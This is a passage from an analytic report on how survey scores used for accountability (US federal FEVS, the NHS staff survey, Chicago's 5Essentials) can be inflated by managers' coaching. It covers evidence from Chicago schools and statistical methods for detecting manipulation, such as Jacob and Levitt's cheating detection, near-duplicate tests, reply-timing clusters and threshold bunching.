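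### Fixed questions, open data and outside control

Surveys do need revising. FEVS had grown to about 100 questions by 2024, and the Partnership, which defends the survey, says its length discouraged people from taking it. Some questions were also poor. For example, staff who disagreed that their workload was reasonable might have had too much work or too little.

But each revision gives the organisation a chance to avoid an awkward comparison. Suppose an agency scores 80, 70, 60 and 40 on the four questions in an index, for an average of 62.5. If it drops the last question and the other scores stay the same, the average rises to 70 and the agency can announce an improvement. Anyone who has the earlier results for each question can recalculate the old average without the dropped question and see that it was also 70. The NHS survey's designers recalculated earlier scores this way when they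 dropped the question on promotion.

If the organiser publishes *microdata*, meaning individual answers with identifying details removed, outsiders can restore the neutral answers, try different weights or compare the same kinds of staff across years. But more detailed data also make it easier to recognise somebody in a small office. Microdata can't correct for a change of wording, because nobody knows how last year's staff would have answered this year's question. To measure the effect of new wording, the organiser has to give the old and new versions to randomly chosen halves of the staff in the same year and compare the answers.

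A legitimate revision should therefore have a named proposer, a public reason and some overlap between versions. In 2018 OPM gave a vague reason and no names, though it was sensible to try the definition in a test version. In 2026 it published its reasons and invited comments, as it had when it last revised the requirements in 2016. But Kupor told agencies to use the ten proposed questions just one week after publishing them, long before the final rule. Cancelling the 2025 survey had also removed the most obvious chance to run the old and new questions together.

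OPM was independent of the agency heads whose staff it surveyed, but its director answers to the president, so one decision could end the survey almost everywhere. With more than 70 agencies running their own surveys, cancelling one does less damage, but each agency head now has many more ways to influence the result. A body independent of both the president and the agency heads would be safer if it also had its own budget and a legal duty to hold the survey on a fixed date. The law would also need a penalty, since the existing duty did not stop agencies from going without a survey in 2025.

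## Do scores lose their meaning? Evidence from Chicago schools

Inflated survey scores can still be useful. If every hospital's score were inflated by five points, their ranking would stay the same. Whether attaching consequences to a score makes it meaningless depends on who inflates their answers and by how much, and few places have the data to check. Chicago's public schools come closest, because researchers have surveyed their teachers and students since the 1990s, first when little depended on the answers and later when a good deal did.

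### From private report to public rating

The South Loop principal's email about neutral answers concerned the 5Essentials Survey, also called My Voice, My School. The UChicago Consortium, a research group at the University of Chicago, developed the survey to find out why some schools improved and others did not. The survey covers five areas, including leadership. For each type of school, the Consortium combines the questions in these areas into 20 *measures*, such as how much teachers trust their principal.

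At first, principals took part voluntarily and got confidential reports, which they could share or keep private. The original study of the survey used data from 1991 to 2005. Elementary schools strong in at least three areas were up to ten times as likely to make substantial gains in reading and maths as schools weak in three or more.

*5Essentials Survey in CPS* (Davis, Shyjka and colleagues, 2021) describes how the stakes then rose. In 2011 the survey went online, became annual and expanded to high schools, and the district published every school's results. Two years later the district announced that it would close more than 50 schools because they had too few pupils, and teachers became much more nervous about anything that might put families off. From 2014 the survey made up 10% of each elementary school's official rating and 5% of each high school's. District officials kept the share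 low, hoping to protect the quality of the answers. The rating was an average on a five-point scale, so a full point's improvement on the survey raised an elementary school's rating by only 0.1.

### What the scores still predicted

*Supporting School Improvement* (Hart, Young and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the survey still predicted which schools would improve, using data from 2011 to 2018 on 535 elementary schools and 207 high schools.

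They first estimated how much each school improved in a year. For attendance, they compared each student's record with the record expected from the student's grade and attendance the year before, then averaged the differences across the school. This meant a school got no credit for just attracting better students. They then checked whether schools improved more if a survey measure had been high the previous spring, or had risen during the year. They ran this test by comparing schools with each other, and again by comparing each school's better years with its worse ones.

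All 22 measures predicted improvement in at least one outcome, though some apply only to elementary schools or only to high schools. In the table below, "strong" means one standard deviation above average. Each figure is for the measure with the largest effect, and the number in brackets is how many measures had a statistically significant positive link.

| Extra improvement, in percentage points | Strong schools compared with average schools | A school's strong years compared with its average years |
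|---|---|---|
| High-school attendance | 3.55 (19 of 20) | 2.14 (7 of 20) |
| Elementary attendance | 0.48 (19 of 20) | 0.54 (19 of 20) |
| First-year high-school students on track to graduate | 3.25 (15 of 20) | 4.06 (18 of 20) |

The impressive figure of 3.55 points comes from the best of 20 measures, which asks teachers whether their school expects students to go to college. The link for the median measure was about half as strong. Most measures also stopped predicting high-school attendance when each school was compared only with itself over time. Hart and colleagues expected weaker results from this comparison because schools whose scores hardly change provide little evidence. But it is the more relevant comparison for inflation, because attendance shouldn't improve just because a principal persuades staff to give higher scores one spring. In elementary schools, the measures held up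 well under this comparison.

The questions on leadership, which principals have most reason to worry about, predicted rather poorly. In high schools, attendance was less than half as strongly linked to teachers' trust in the principal as to expectations about college, and only about a quarter as strongly linked to the measure of instructional leadership. Neither leadership link was significant within schools. Coaching could explain this pattern, but it could also arise if good leaders help students mainly by improving the other four areas, as the theory behind the survey holds.

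Hart and colleagues recognised that exaggerated answers could weaken the survey's predictions, but they pooled all the years instead of comparing results before and after 2014. If the correlation between a measure and later improvement were 0.5 in three years before the survey counted and 0.2 in four years afterwards, the pooled figure would be about 0.33. With this many schools, that would still be highly significant, and readers could not tell from it that the survey had lost most of its predictive power.

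Another difficulty is that attendance and the share of students on track also counted toward a high school's rating, at 10% each. A school under pressure might inflate its grades or attendance records as well as its survey results, and the two would still rise together. But the survey also predicted scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, which are much harder for a school to fake. Reading scores improved by up to 25 points more in strong schools than in average ones, and by up to 8 points more in a school's own strong years.

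In later work, the measures predicted improvement in both high-poverty and low-poverty schools, according to 5Essentials' *About the Survey*. In all of this research, the Consortium is checking its own product, and its sister organisation, UChicago Impact, runs the survey for schools across the country. But the Consortium published its full results, including some awkward ones. For example, elementary schools where students reported more demanding English and maths lessons had smaller improvements in grades, possibly because harder work earns lower marks.

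### No more strange answers than before

Researchers at the Consortium had worried that publishing the survey results would put pressure on teachers and students to make their schools look good. In *Adopting School Climate Surveys Under ESSA*, Sebring, Allensworth and McDaniel (2017), who all worked at the Consortium, reported that response rates rose after publication, unusual response patterns did not increase, and the survey continued to predict student outcomes.

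This statement is about publication. On the ratings, Sebring and colleagues said only that the change had raised the same worry again and that Chicago was in the middle of the dilemma. They gave no figures on response patterns. Hart and colleagues reported response rates, and dated publication to 2013 rather than 2011. The rate among teachers rose from 65% in the 2011–12 school year to 81% in 2012–13, then stayed at about that level when the survey began to count toward ratings.

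A lack of unusual patterns is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The survey's scoring method is based on some statements being easier to agree with than others, so it can detect random answers, but it can't distinguish a teacher who moves all her answers up one step from one who is slightly happier.

### What principals and teachers said

In 2019, Davis and colleagues, who also worked with the Consortium, interviewed principals, assistant principals and teachers at three elementary schools and three high schools, along with seven leadership coaches and three district officials. Their findings mostly reflect poorly on the Consortium's survey, which makes them easier to believe.

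Leaders at all six schools set their priorities by the official rating, giving most of their attention to test scores and other results that counted for more than the survey. But four principals said they could influence survey results, and one called the survey "relatively easy to manage". An elementary principal who wanted a better rating said her survey score was easier to raise than her academic results. The survey's low weight evidently didn't remove the temptation to influence it. Even 5% of a rating is worth pursuing if a higher survey score takes two staff meetings and higher test scores take years of work.

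Some principals coached their staff. One asked teachers to be honest but to take their complaints to meetings of the school's council instead of the survey, because "we can't afford to lose the points". A teacher said that colleagues who didn't choose "agree" or "strongly agree" were seen as holding the school back. Leaders also chose who would supervise students taking the survey, preferring staff whom students liked. At least two elementary school leaders supervised all their students themselves, which may well have made it hard for the students to criticise the school.

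Leaders at more than half of the schools reportedly ran practice surveys, usually a few weeks before the real one. One teacher received a form with exactly the same questions and thought this was against the rules. Another said her principal's practice form listed improvements he had made, such as three 20-minute slots every Tuesday when staff could come and talk to him. Leaders used the answers to fix small problems, or to explain what a question meant before staff took the real survey.

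Practice surveys can be a legitimate way to find and fix problems. If teachers complain that they can never get hold of the principal and he sets aside time for them, the school has improved sooner than it would have if he had waited for the official survey. But two weeks is too short to fix much else. Most of the teachers saw the exercise as a way of protecting the score, and at least one believed it had exposed who said what. Listing the principal's achievements beside the questions coaches teachers on how to answer, even if the form also has other purposes.

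Nearly a quarter of the teachers, roughly seven of about 30, said that the publicity or the link to ratings had influenced how they thought about the survey or took part in it. Some came close to admitting false answers. One member of a school's leadership team, afraid that the school might close, said "I'm gonna say what I need to say" to keep it open. Others felt torn, because they loved their school and didn't want their criticism to hurt it. A few had given the wrong gender, job or length of service so that nobody could identify them.

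Some of the pressure on scores was downward. Leaders at all six schools suspected some staff of using the survey to punish them. Several teachers said they had colleagues who did this, although none admitted to doing it themselves. Three principals had made changes that they expected to lower their scores, and one was "very disappointed" when his leadership results did fall. A principal less willing to accept a low score might have put off a useful but unpopular reform until after the survey, which is the kind of distortion described in the second half of Campbell's law.

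A school's survey results counted only if at least half of its teachers and half of its students replied. If too few did, the district spread the survey's points across the rest of the rating, so a school expecting a terrible result could also have gained by discouraging replies. Principals seem to have missed this incentive, and several believed that a low response rate would lose them points.

None of the 42 school staff spoke in favour of counting the survey in the rating. Few people ask to be graded on another measure, so this is weak evidence about whether the answers were false. It does show that the policy had little support among the people it relied on to answer honestly.

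We can't tell from six schools how common any of this was in a district with more than 500. Davis and colleagues left out schools with consistently very high or very low scores, and four of the six had outside coaches, which is unusual. Even if the teachers had been a random sample of the district, seven out of 30 would be compatible with a true share of about 12% to 41%. The teachers who agreed to talk may also have been less worried about being identified than those who refused.

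### How both findings can be true

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hart and colleagues tested whether schools with higher scores improved more, while the interviews describe pressures that could raise scores in many schools at once. Suppose that schools' true percent positive scores average 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and have a correlation of 0.50 with later improvement. Different kinds of inflation would have very different effects:

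| Inflation | Average score | Correlation with later improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0.50 |
| Every school adds 10 points | 70 | 0.50 |
| Schools add 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 | 70 | 0.45 |
| Schools add 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 | 70 | 0.35 |
| Every school closes half its gap to 90, so the weakest add most | 75 | 0.50 |

(The third and fourth rows assume that a school's inflation is unrelated to its quality.)

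Inflation barely changes correlations unless some schools inflate much more than others. A researcher who saw the correlation in the third row would probably conclude that the survey was working well, although the average score is 10 points too high. The survey would still be unfair to particular schools. If two schools truly differ by five points, the weaker one would score higher about a quarter of the time.

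Manipulation could even be the reason a correlation persists. An energetic, well-organised principal may be better than her peers both at getting students to turn up and at getting teachers to tick "strongly agree". Her school's high score would then predict good attendance, but partly because she is good at coaching teachers' answers.

So the Chicago scores very probably still contain information about which schools are better. For example, leaders at one of the high schools were surprised when students said they felt unsafe, and investigated. They found that students were worried about crowded corridors and toilets with a collapsing ceiling, so the school renovated the toilets and put more staff in the corridors. But neither study can show whether the scores were too high. If a quarter of teachers answered every question one step more favourably, the mean score would rise by about 0.6 on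 the NHS's 0 to 10 scale, six times the national fall in engagement in 2025.

The effect of inflation therefore depends on how a regulator uses the scores. If inflation is uniform, it doesn't change how organisations rank, but it makes trends unreliable and lets too many organisations meet a fixed standard. The Chicago evidence offers little reassurance to a regulator that wants to know whether staff feel safer than they did three years ago.

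The low weight may also have kept inflation down. In *Walking a Fine Line*, Jordan and Hamilton (2020) found eight US states that included surveys in their school accountability formulas, mostly with a weight of 5% to 10%. They think a weight this low can help guard against gaming. Pennsylvania left its surveys out of the formula because officials there largely agreed that schools could game them. North Dakota gave its survey a weight of 30% in elementary and middle schools. We can't tell from Chicago whether scores would keep their meaning at that weight, or when a manager's pay depends on them.

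### What an audit measure would add

Education researchers met the same problem with exams and dealt with it by giving pupils a second test. In 1991 Daniel Koretz and his colleagues reported on a large urban district that had switched from one high-stakes test to another. Scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test. They scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when that test was high-stakes. Teachers had apparently got better at preparing pupils for whichever test was high-stakes at the time.

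Koretz and Sheila Barron later compared Kentucky's state test, which brought rewards and penalties for schools, with a national test that did not. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and hardly changed on the national one. Correlating state test scores with later success could not have revealed this discrepancy, because the problem was the size of the gain.

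For a staff survey, an audit measure could put the same questions to a random sample of staff at the same time of year, through an independent body that never publishes results for a single school or hospital. The two surveys might differ from the start, for instance because different people reply, so the changes are what matter:

**estimated inflation = change in official score − change in audit score**

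If the official score rises from 60 to 70 while the audit score rises from 58 to 61, about seven of the ten points are probably inflation. With 1,000 respondents a year, the change in the audit score would have a margin of error of about four points either way. That is precise enough to check a district or a national health service, but a school with 40 teachers has too few respondents.

Opinions are harder to audit than reading. A child can't easily read better because a test has no stakes, but a teacher will answer differently only if she believes the survey has no stakes. If she fears being identified, or is loyal to her school, she may flatter it in both surveys, and the audit won't detect the flattery. Staff may also distrust the unofficial survey. At one Chicago school that ran its own open-ended questionnaire, a teacher told Davis and colleagues that staff could be "a little more honest"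 on it than on the official survey, but some of her colleagues suspected that the principal would use it to find his critics.

Some easier checks are also possible in Chicago. Illinois uses the same survey statewide but, as Jordan and Hamilton explain, the state's formula gives schools credit only for taking part, not for their scores. If Chicago's scores rose faster than those elsewhere in Illinois after 2014, that would suggest inflation. The district issued no ratings in 2020 or 2021, so inflated scores might have dropped then, though the pandemic would make any drop hard to interpret. Researchers could also repeat a 2009 Consortium study in which teachers' answers predicted whether a school kept its teachers. Teacher retention did not count towards a high school's rating, so schools had less reason to manipulate retention than scores.

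Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of scores from the NHS Staff Survey or FEVS. The NHS could start with its quarterly survey, which repeats the engagement questions but supplies none of the survey measures in the oversight framework. If a trust's engagement score rose in the annual survey but not in the quarterly one, the difference would be worth investigating, although different staff may answer the two. The federal government has no comparison as close, since the Partnership for Public Service's 2025 survey is not directly comparable with FEVS. Resignations might be a better check, because giving a falsely positive survey answer does not give an unhappy employee a reason to stay.

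## Statistical signs of manipulation

An audit measure can show that scores across a whole district are inflated, but it rarely shows which schools a regulator should visit. Most regulators have no audit measure, only the survey data. Manipulation sometimes leaves traces in that data, such as a score that jumps one year and collapses the next, or 12 replies from one ward within an hour.

The best-tested methods for finding such traces come from school exams, where some teachers went further than coaching and changed pupils' answers.

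### How Jacob and Levitt found cheating teachers

The economists Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), analysed the answers that Chicago pupils in grades three to seven gave on multiple-choice reading and maths tests between 1993 and 2000. School staff erased stray pencil marks from the answer sheets before handing them in, so they could also have corrected wrong answers.

Jacob and Levitt looked for gains that didn't last. A child who has really learned fractions will still know them next year, but she can't take a forged answer sheet with her to the next class. For each class they calculated:

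**score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²**

The ranks run from 0 for the smallest gain in the city to 1 for the largest. If a class ranks at 0.95 one year and the same pupils rank at 0.05 the next, it scores 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. If the pupils instead made average progress in the second year, as they might after a year with a brilliant teacher, the class would score about 1.15. A class that was average in both years would score 0.5.

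They also looked for unusual patterns in the answers. They predicted each pupil's answers from her background and other test scores, then found the block of identical answers in each class that was least likely to have arisen by chance. They checked how similar the class's answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated on certain questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

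Short-lived score gains and strange answers can each occur without cheating. The two were largely unrelated in most classes, but among the classes with the strangest answers, the share with a large, short-lived gain rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt attributed this excess to cheating. They estimated that staff cheated on at least one of four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes each year, depending on the cutoffs used.

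In spring 2002, the school district let researchers check their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classes under controlled conditions a few weeks after the real test.

| Type of class (reading) | Gain from 2001 to the real 2002 test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain and strange answers | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Strange answers but no large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gain and normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
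| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The classes suspected of cheating lost more than half of their gain within weeks, while the classes that seemed to have excellent teachers kept theirs. The district had used statistics to identify the suspect classes, but the retests provided much better evidence. It used the retests to start disciplinary action against several teachers and principals.

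Jacob and Levitt's method was poor at catching moderate cheating. They tested it by altering students' answers themselves. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected only 4% of cases. Even when they corrected six answers for half the class, it detected fewer than 60%. Class scores fluctuate so much from year to year that a modest amount of cheating doesn't stand out.

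Manipulation is even harder to detect in staff surveys, because a question such as whether a manager listens has no correct answer, and an honest opinion can improve one year and get worse the next.

### A jump followed by a reversal

The calculation for short-lived gains also works for survey scores if organisations are ranked by how much their scores change each year. It would pick out the Chemical Safety Board, which would score close to 2. Satisfaction there rose by 22 points in 2017, after staff heard that Congress might abolish the agency, and fell by 18 points in 2018. The rise was the largest at any agency with fewer than 1,000 staff, and PEER called the fall in morale one of the sharpest anywhere.

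But very few people produced these swings. By Government Executive's figures (89% of 43 employees, or about 38 replies), a 22-point swing represents about eight people. By OPM's later count of 32 respondents, it represents seven, though not necessarily the same seven on every question. The response rate was not unusual for the agency, having been 94.3% in 2012, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *2012 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results* (2012), and 91.7% in 2016.

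The usual way to ask whether a rise could be chance is to calculate a margin of error. For a random sample of n people, the 95% margin on a percentage near 50 is:

**margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)**

For 32 people, the margin of error is about 17 points either way for a single year and about 24 points for a change between two years. By this calculation, a 22-point rise on a single question could just about be due to chance.

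However, the CSB invited all its staff rather than a random sample, and probably only four people out of 36 failed to reply in 2017. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin of error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of people invited and n is the number who replied. The margin for 2017 shrinks to about 6 points and the margin for the change to about 8, so the rise looks overwhelming. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) seems to make the same adjustment. Its *2018 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey* (2018), a report for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, gives a margin of 5 points when 77 of 94 employees replied. Without the adjustment, the margin would be 11 points.

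Neither margin helps much in detecting coaching. The smaller one allows only for the few people who didn't reply, and it rests on the doubtful assumption that they were a random selection of staff. It leaves no real doubt that answers at the CSB changed, but coaching, a popular new boss or the departure of a few unhappy employees would each change them. The larger margin wrongly treats the staff as a random sample from a huge pool of similar employees.

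A better yardstick is how much the agency's scores normally move. The Chemical Safety Board's 2016 results give its scores on another FEVS index, employee engagement, as 63, 52, 55, 44 and 58 over five years. The yearly changes were 11, 3, 11 and 14 points, all before the alleged pressure. Scores on single questions moved further. The Chemical Safety Board's *2014 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey* (2014) shows that the share of staff who felt encouraged to find better ways of doing things fell from 62% to 36% in 2013, then rose to 55% the next year. If a typical swing is about 10 points, the 22-point rise was roughly twice the normal size, which is unusual but not astonishing.

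### Why the biggest gain is partly luck

The CSB's rise also attracted attention because it was the biggest. OPM ranked 41 small agencies in 2018. If nothing really changed at any of them, but their scores moved at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, the largest gain would still average about 22 points. That figure exaggerates the role of luck, because many of those agencies are bigger than the CSB and have steadier scores. If only a dozen had scores as volatile as the CSB's, the largest gain would average about 16 points.

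Government Executive's *The 6 Agencies Where Employee Happiness Has Improved the Most* (2017) lists gains of 10 to 22 points at the six most improved small agencies, but only 5 or 6 points at the six most improved large ones. It suggests that new management can change a small workforce faster. That may well be true, but chance alone would produce the same pattern, because average scores vary more in small groups.

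Scores for offices within agencies can change even more. In the general manager's office at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, satisfaction rose from 52 to 84 in one year. Judging from the agency's overall scores, the office had only about 15 respondents, so the rise amounts to around five people. Satisfaction in the technical director's office fell by 8 points the same year, and the agency's overall score stayed at 48.

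Luck also produces reversals. An agency that ranks first partly through luck will probably score lower the next year. A coached year followed by an honest one produces the same pattern, and so could two changes of leadership in two years. The National Labor Relations Board was among the most improved large agencies in 2017, with a gain of 6 points in satisfaction, but the next year it lost 12.6 points on the similar index that the Partnership for Public Service (2018) uses for its ranking. A search for jumps and reversals would probably flag it too.

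### Answers that look too much alike

If a manager tells everyone to tick "agree", the answers should bunch together. The obvious measure of bunching is the standard deviation of the answers within a unit. In 2016, when the CSB asked 33 staff whether they would recommend it as a place to work, 2 strongly agreed, 11 agreed, 7 were neutral, 5 disagreed and 8 strongly disagreed. The standard deviation was 3.2 on a 0 to 10 scale like the NHS's. Suppose seven of the critics then switched to "agree", raising percent positive from 39 to 61. If all seven had strongly disagreed before, the standard deviation would fall to 2.3. If five had disagreed and two had strongly disagreed, it would fall only to 3.0.

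A real improvement that won over the same seven people would have the same effect. Answers also bunch together when the average is close to the top of the scale. A unit's spread is therefore suspicious only if it is much smaller than in other units with the same average. Some coaching widens the spread, because staff who obey an instruction to avoid neutral answers, like the one at South Loop Elementary School, move towards both ends of the scale. Nobody seems to have published a test of this measure on staff surveys.

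A simpler check is to count the people who give the same answer to every question in a block. It works best if one question is worded in the opposite direction. Somebody who strongly agrees both that she enjoys her job and that she dreads going to work probably wasn't reading the questions. The check can flag staff who were told to tick the top box for every question, but it will also flag tired staff who just want to finish. If every question is worded favourably, it will also flag people who are simply happy at work.

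Agreement on one question may be more revealing. At Miss Brave's school in New York, administrators suggested that a weekly homework sheet counted as contact with parents. If teachers had accepted this, their answers on parental contact would have become more favourable and more uniform, while their answers on related subjects stayed the same. The same pattern could arise innocently if the school had started holding more parents' evenings. Jacob and Levitt use the same idea when they check whether similar answers are concentrated on certain questions.

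### The dispute over near-duplicate records

Pollsters have argued about respondents whose answers are nearly identical. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, wanted to catch polling firms that invent interviews by copying real ones and altering a few answers. They counted a respondent as a near duplicate if he or she matched another respondent on more than 85% of questions. If more than 5% of a survey's respondents were near duplicates, they considered falsification likely. Nearly one in five of the more than 1,000 international survey datasets they checked failed the test. *Can you trust international surveys* (2016), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, noted that the datasets they checked came from some of the most respected surveys in the field, including two of the Pew Research Center's.

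Kuriakose and Robbins based the 85% cutoff partly on simulations. They generated 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions, and no respondent matched another on more than 85% of the answers. Across decades of two large American surveys, they found only 35 near duplicates.

Pew's researchers replied that the simulation had apparently given each answer an even chance of being "yes", whereas on real questions most people often agree. In *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) repeated the simulation but let the share answering "yes" vary from question to question. In the median simulated survey, 15% of respondents were near duplicates with 60 questions, and 91% were with 20 questions. They also tried the test on four of Pew's own telephone polls in the United States, where supervisors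 monitor the interviewers and fraud is unlikely, and found that between 12% and 39% of respondents were near duplicates. In a large survey about religion, 39% of Mormons were near duplicates but 1% of Jews were, presumably because Mormons' beliefs and practices are more alike.

Pew was defending its own work, but its argument against a fixed cutoff is convincing. Some of the surveys that failed the test may still contain fraudulent data. Pew's president, Dimock, accepted in *Data Quality Deserves an Honest Discussion* (2016) that fraud is always possible. Robbins still maintained that near matches are suspicious in a reply published by Good Authority, *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016).

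The near-duplicate test would constantly flag responses in a staff survey. The NHS engagement score uses nine questions, so two people are near duplicates if they give the same answer to eight of them. In a trust with 2,000 respondents, anyone who ticks "agree" for almost every question will have many near duplicates. The test is also designed to find invented respondents rather than coached ones. Inventing respondents would be difficult in the NHS, where the contractor gives everyone a personal login, but easier in a survey that anyone with the link can answer.

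### Surges and clustered replies

The timing of responses can reveal manipulation even when the answers look normal. In January 2019 the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees anonymously review their employers and give them up to five stars. According to BenefitsPRO's *Companies fudging Glassdoor ratings to win talent* (2019), more than 400 companies' ratings had risen sharply after a surge of positive reviews in a single month. Ask The Headhunter's *Wrong information at Glassdoor* quotes the Journal as saying that the companies had "unusually large single-month increases in reviews", so the analysis seems to have flagged them by the number of reviews. LAist's *Not as transparent as advertised* names SpaceX, Slack and LinkedIn among the companies.

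A surge in reviews means only that something prompted people to write. A company may have asked all its staff for honest reviews, or hired hundreds of enthusiastic new employees. If angry former employees had written most of the earlier reviews, a surge could even make the rating more accurate.

Employee reviews of the mortgage company Guaranteed Rate averaged 2.1 stars until the chief executive asked staff to contribute. Within a couple of months the average was 4.1, according to *Skewing Glassdoor Reviews*, a blog post about the Journal's findings. Employees reported being emailed about a "collective responsibility to provide positive feedback" and asked for "a strong five-star rating". This written coaching is much stronger evidence of manipulation than the surge in ratings. The average had risen to 4.2 by the time the post appeared, so a check for ratings falling back after a surge would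 have missed this case.

The equivalent check for staff surveys looks at when replies arrive. The contractor could calculate the largest share of each unit's replies received within one hour, and compare it with the share in similar units after the same reminder email. Simmons and colleagues list timestamps and interview length among pollsters' standard checks, and an online questionnaire can record both. A cluster of replies could mean that a manager sat the whole team down together, or that one person filled in several forms. It could also mean that the ward has only one computer free at the end of a shift, or that a considerate manager gave everyone half an hour of paid time to respond.

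When many replies arrive together, the answers can help to show why. Suppose 12 of a unit's 30 replies arrive within an hour and are 90% positive, while the other 18 are 50% positive. That gap would be a reason to ask who organised the session and whether they stayed in the room. It might also have arisen because the most contented staff were the ones who attended.

### Gains only where they count

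A manager who coaches staff has little reason to bother with questions that don't affect the score. One can therefore compare the two kinds of question, and subtract the same comparison for similar organisations to allow for events that affected everybody:

**excess gain = (counted − uncounted change here) − (counted − uncounted change elsewhere)**

If a trust's scores rise by 6 points on counted questions and by 1 on uncounted ones, while scores at similar trusts rise by 2 and 1, the excess gain is 4 points.

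Some pupils in special or bilingual education took the tests without their scores counting in the official results. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating was about 20% more likely when the share of a class whose scores counted was 10 percentage points higher. Teachers who cheated were also less likely to alter the answer sheets of pupils whose scores didn't count.

An excess gain can also reflect the real improvement a regulator wants. If a trust improves how it handles safety concerns because those questions count, scores on them should rise faster than scores on the rest. A change of wording can also produce a gap. The Office of Personnel Management altered several questions in 2018, for instance replacing work "unit" with work "group", according to its *2018 Governmentwide Management Report*.

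The comparison also misses coaching that makes staff more favourable about everything. At the CSB in 2017, the satisfaction score rose by 22 points, and the share of staff who called senior leaders honest rose by 35. The honesty question isn't part of the score, so the comparison would have shown nothing wrong.

### Results just above the line

When consequences depend on a fixed threshold, analysts can compare the number of organisations just below it with the number just above. Suppose a regulator requires 60% positive responses, and 12 organisations score between 58% and 60% while 28 score between 60% and 62%. Without the threshold, one would expect about 20 in each band, and 28 or more would fall in the upper band by chance less than 1% of the time. About eight organisations probably scored above the threshold because it existed. Analysts can't tell from the counts which eight these were,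 or whether they coached their staff or worked harder.

Chicago's exam rules created an incentive of this kind, because the district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. In an earlier version of their paper, Jacob and Levitt found that teachers cheated most often for pupils who had been somewhat below the national average and could reach the norm with a few extra correct answers.

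Bunching is less likely in the NHS, where the thresholds apply to an average of many measures, so a trust would find it hard to aim precisely at one. The reporting threshold of ten respondents might be more useful to examine. A surplus of teams with eight or nine replies could mean that managers with unhappy teams were discouraging the last few people from responding. A surplus of teams with ten or eleven probably just means that someone urged each team to reach ten.

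### Scores that part company with events

Survey scores can also be checked against what staff do. One can rank organisations by their change in satisfaction and by their change in resignations, then look for places where both rose sharply. The CSB had such a mismatch between 2015 and 2018. By PEER's count it lost more than half of its investigators, yet its satisfaction score was higher at the end of the period than at the start. (PEER itself blamed the departures on falling morale.)

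High turnover alongside high satisfaction scores can have innocent explanations. Scores can rise because unhappy staff have left, and people also leave good employers for better pay. A rise in complaints is even more ambiguous, because staff who have started to trust the complaints system may use it more. A gap between the official score and an audit measure has fewer innocent explanations than either, provided that similar people answered both.

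### What a flag is worth

When manipulation is rare, many of the units that even a good test flags will be honest. Suppose 25 of 500 units (5%) manipulate their surveys, and a test detects 60% of manipulators and wrongly flags 2% of honest units. On average, it would detect 15 manipulators and miss the other ten. It would also flag 9.5 of the 475 honest units, so about four in ten flagged units would be honest.

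These error rates are optimistic because they are close to what Jacob and Levitt achieved in simulations of fairly blatant cheating, using every pupil's answers to questions with correct answers. The results get much worse if manipulation is rarer or more moderate.

| Assumptions, with 2% of honest units flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% manipulate, test detects 60% | 15 | 9.5 | 61% |
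| 1% manipulate, test detects 60% | 3 | 9.9 | 23% |
| 5% manipulate, test detects 4% | 1 | 9.5 | 10% |

Combining signs can greatly reduce the number of honest units flagged. If a regulator required two independent signs, each with the original error rates, it would flag nine manipulators and on average only 0.2 honest units. But the signs would have to be independent in honest units, and in staff surveys they often aren't. A new chief executive can cause a jump, a reversal and a wave of resignations at once, and very small units will produce odd results of every kind.

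Flagging an organisation for any one of several signs increases false positives. If seven independent tests each flag 2% of honest organisations, about 13% of honest organisations will fail at least one, or about 63 out of 475. An investigator could make any of them look guilty by leaving out the tests it passed.

A flag therefore justifies opening an inquiry, but not punishing anybody. Simmons and colleagues similarly recommend following up suspicious patterns in polls with the firm that collected the data. In a staff survey, investigators could look for emails and briefing slides, ask staff privately what managers had told them, or repeat a few questions under independent control. If they found an email like the one at Guaranteed Rate, they would hardly need the statistics.

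### Why moderate coaching goes unnoticed

All these methods look for units that differ from other units or from their own past, so they can miss small, widespread manipulation. If managers everywhere persuaded one in ten respondents to answer each five-point question one step more favourably, every unit's mean would rise by up to 0.25 on a 0 to 10 scale. If a fifth of staff would otherwise have been neutral, percent positive would rise by about 2 points. Nobody would notice that rise at an agency as small as the CSB, where swings of 10 points are normal.

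In a trust with 5,000 respondents there is less random noise, so a rise of 2 points would be visible, but it would look exactly like a modest real improvement. If managers repeat the coaching every year, the score does not fall back. The spread of answers barely changes, and replies arrive at the usual times. If managers simply tell staff to be positive, scores on uncounted questions rise as well. No unit stands out, because all of them have been coached in the same way.

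Glassdoor may be an example of how hard it is to tell manipulation from a real improvement in job satisfaction. BenefitsPRO reported that only 17% of reviews gave five stars at the beginning of 2013, and that the share had steadily increased since. More and more companies may have been asking for good reviews, or a stronger job market may have made people happier at work. One-month surges can identify some of the companies that asked clumsily, but they don't show how much each cause contributed to the gradual rise.

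Uniform coaching is easiest to detect when the survey first carries consequences. If a regulator starts using the survey for accountability in a randomly chosen half of its organisations, and in the other half a year later, it can compare the two groups' scores during that year. This comparison is no longer possible once the survey counts for every organisation. If scores rise faster in the first group, the difference would include any real improvement caused by the incentive, so the regulator would still need an audit measure to separate improvement from inflation.

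## Rules and question designs that limit manipulation

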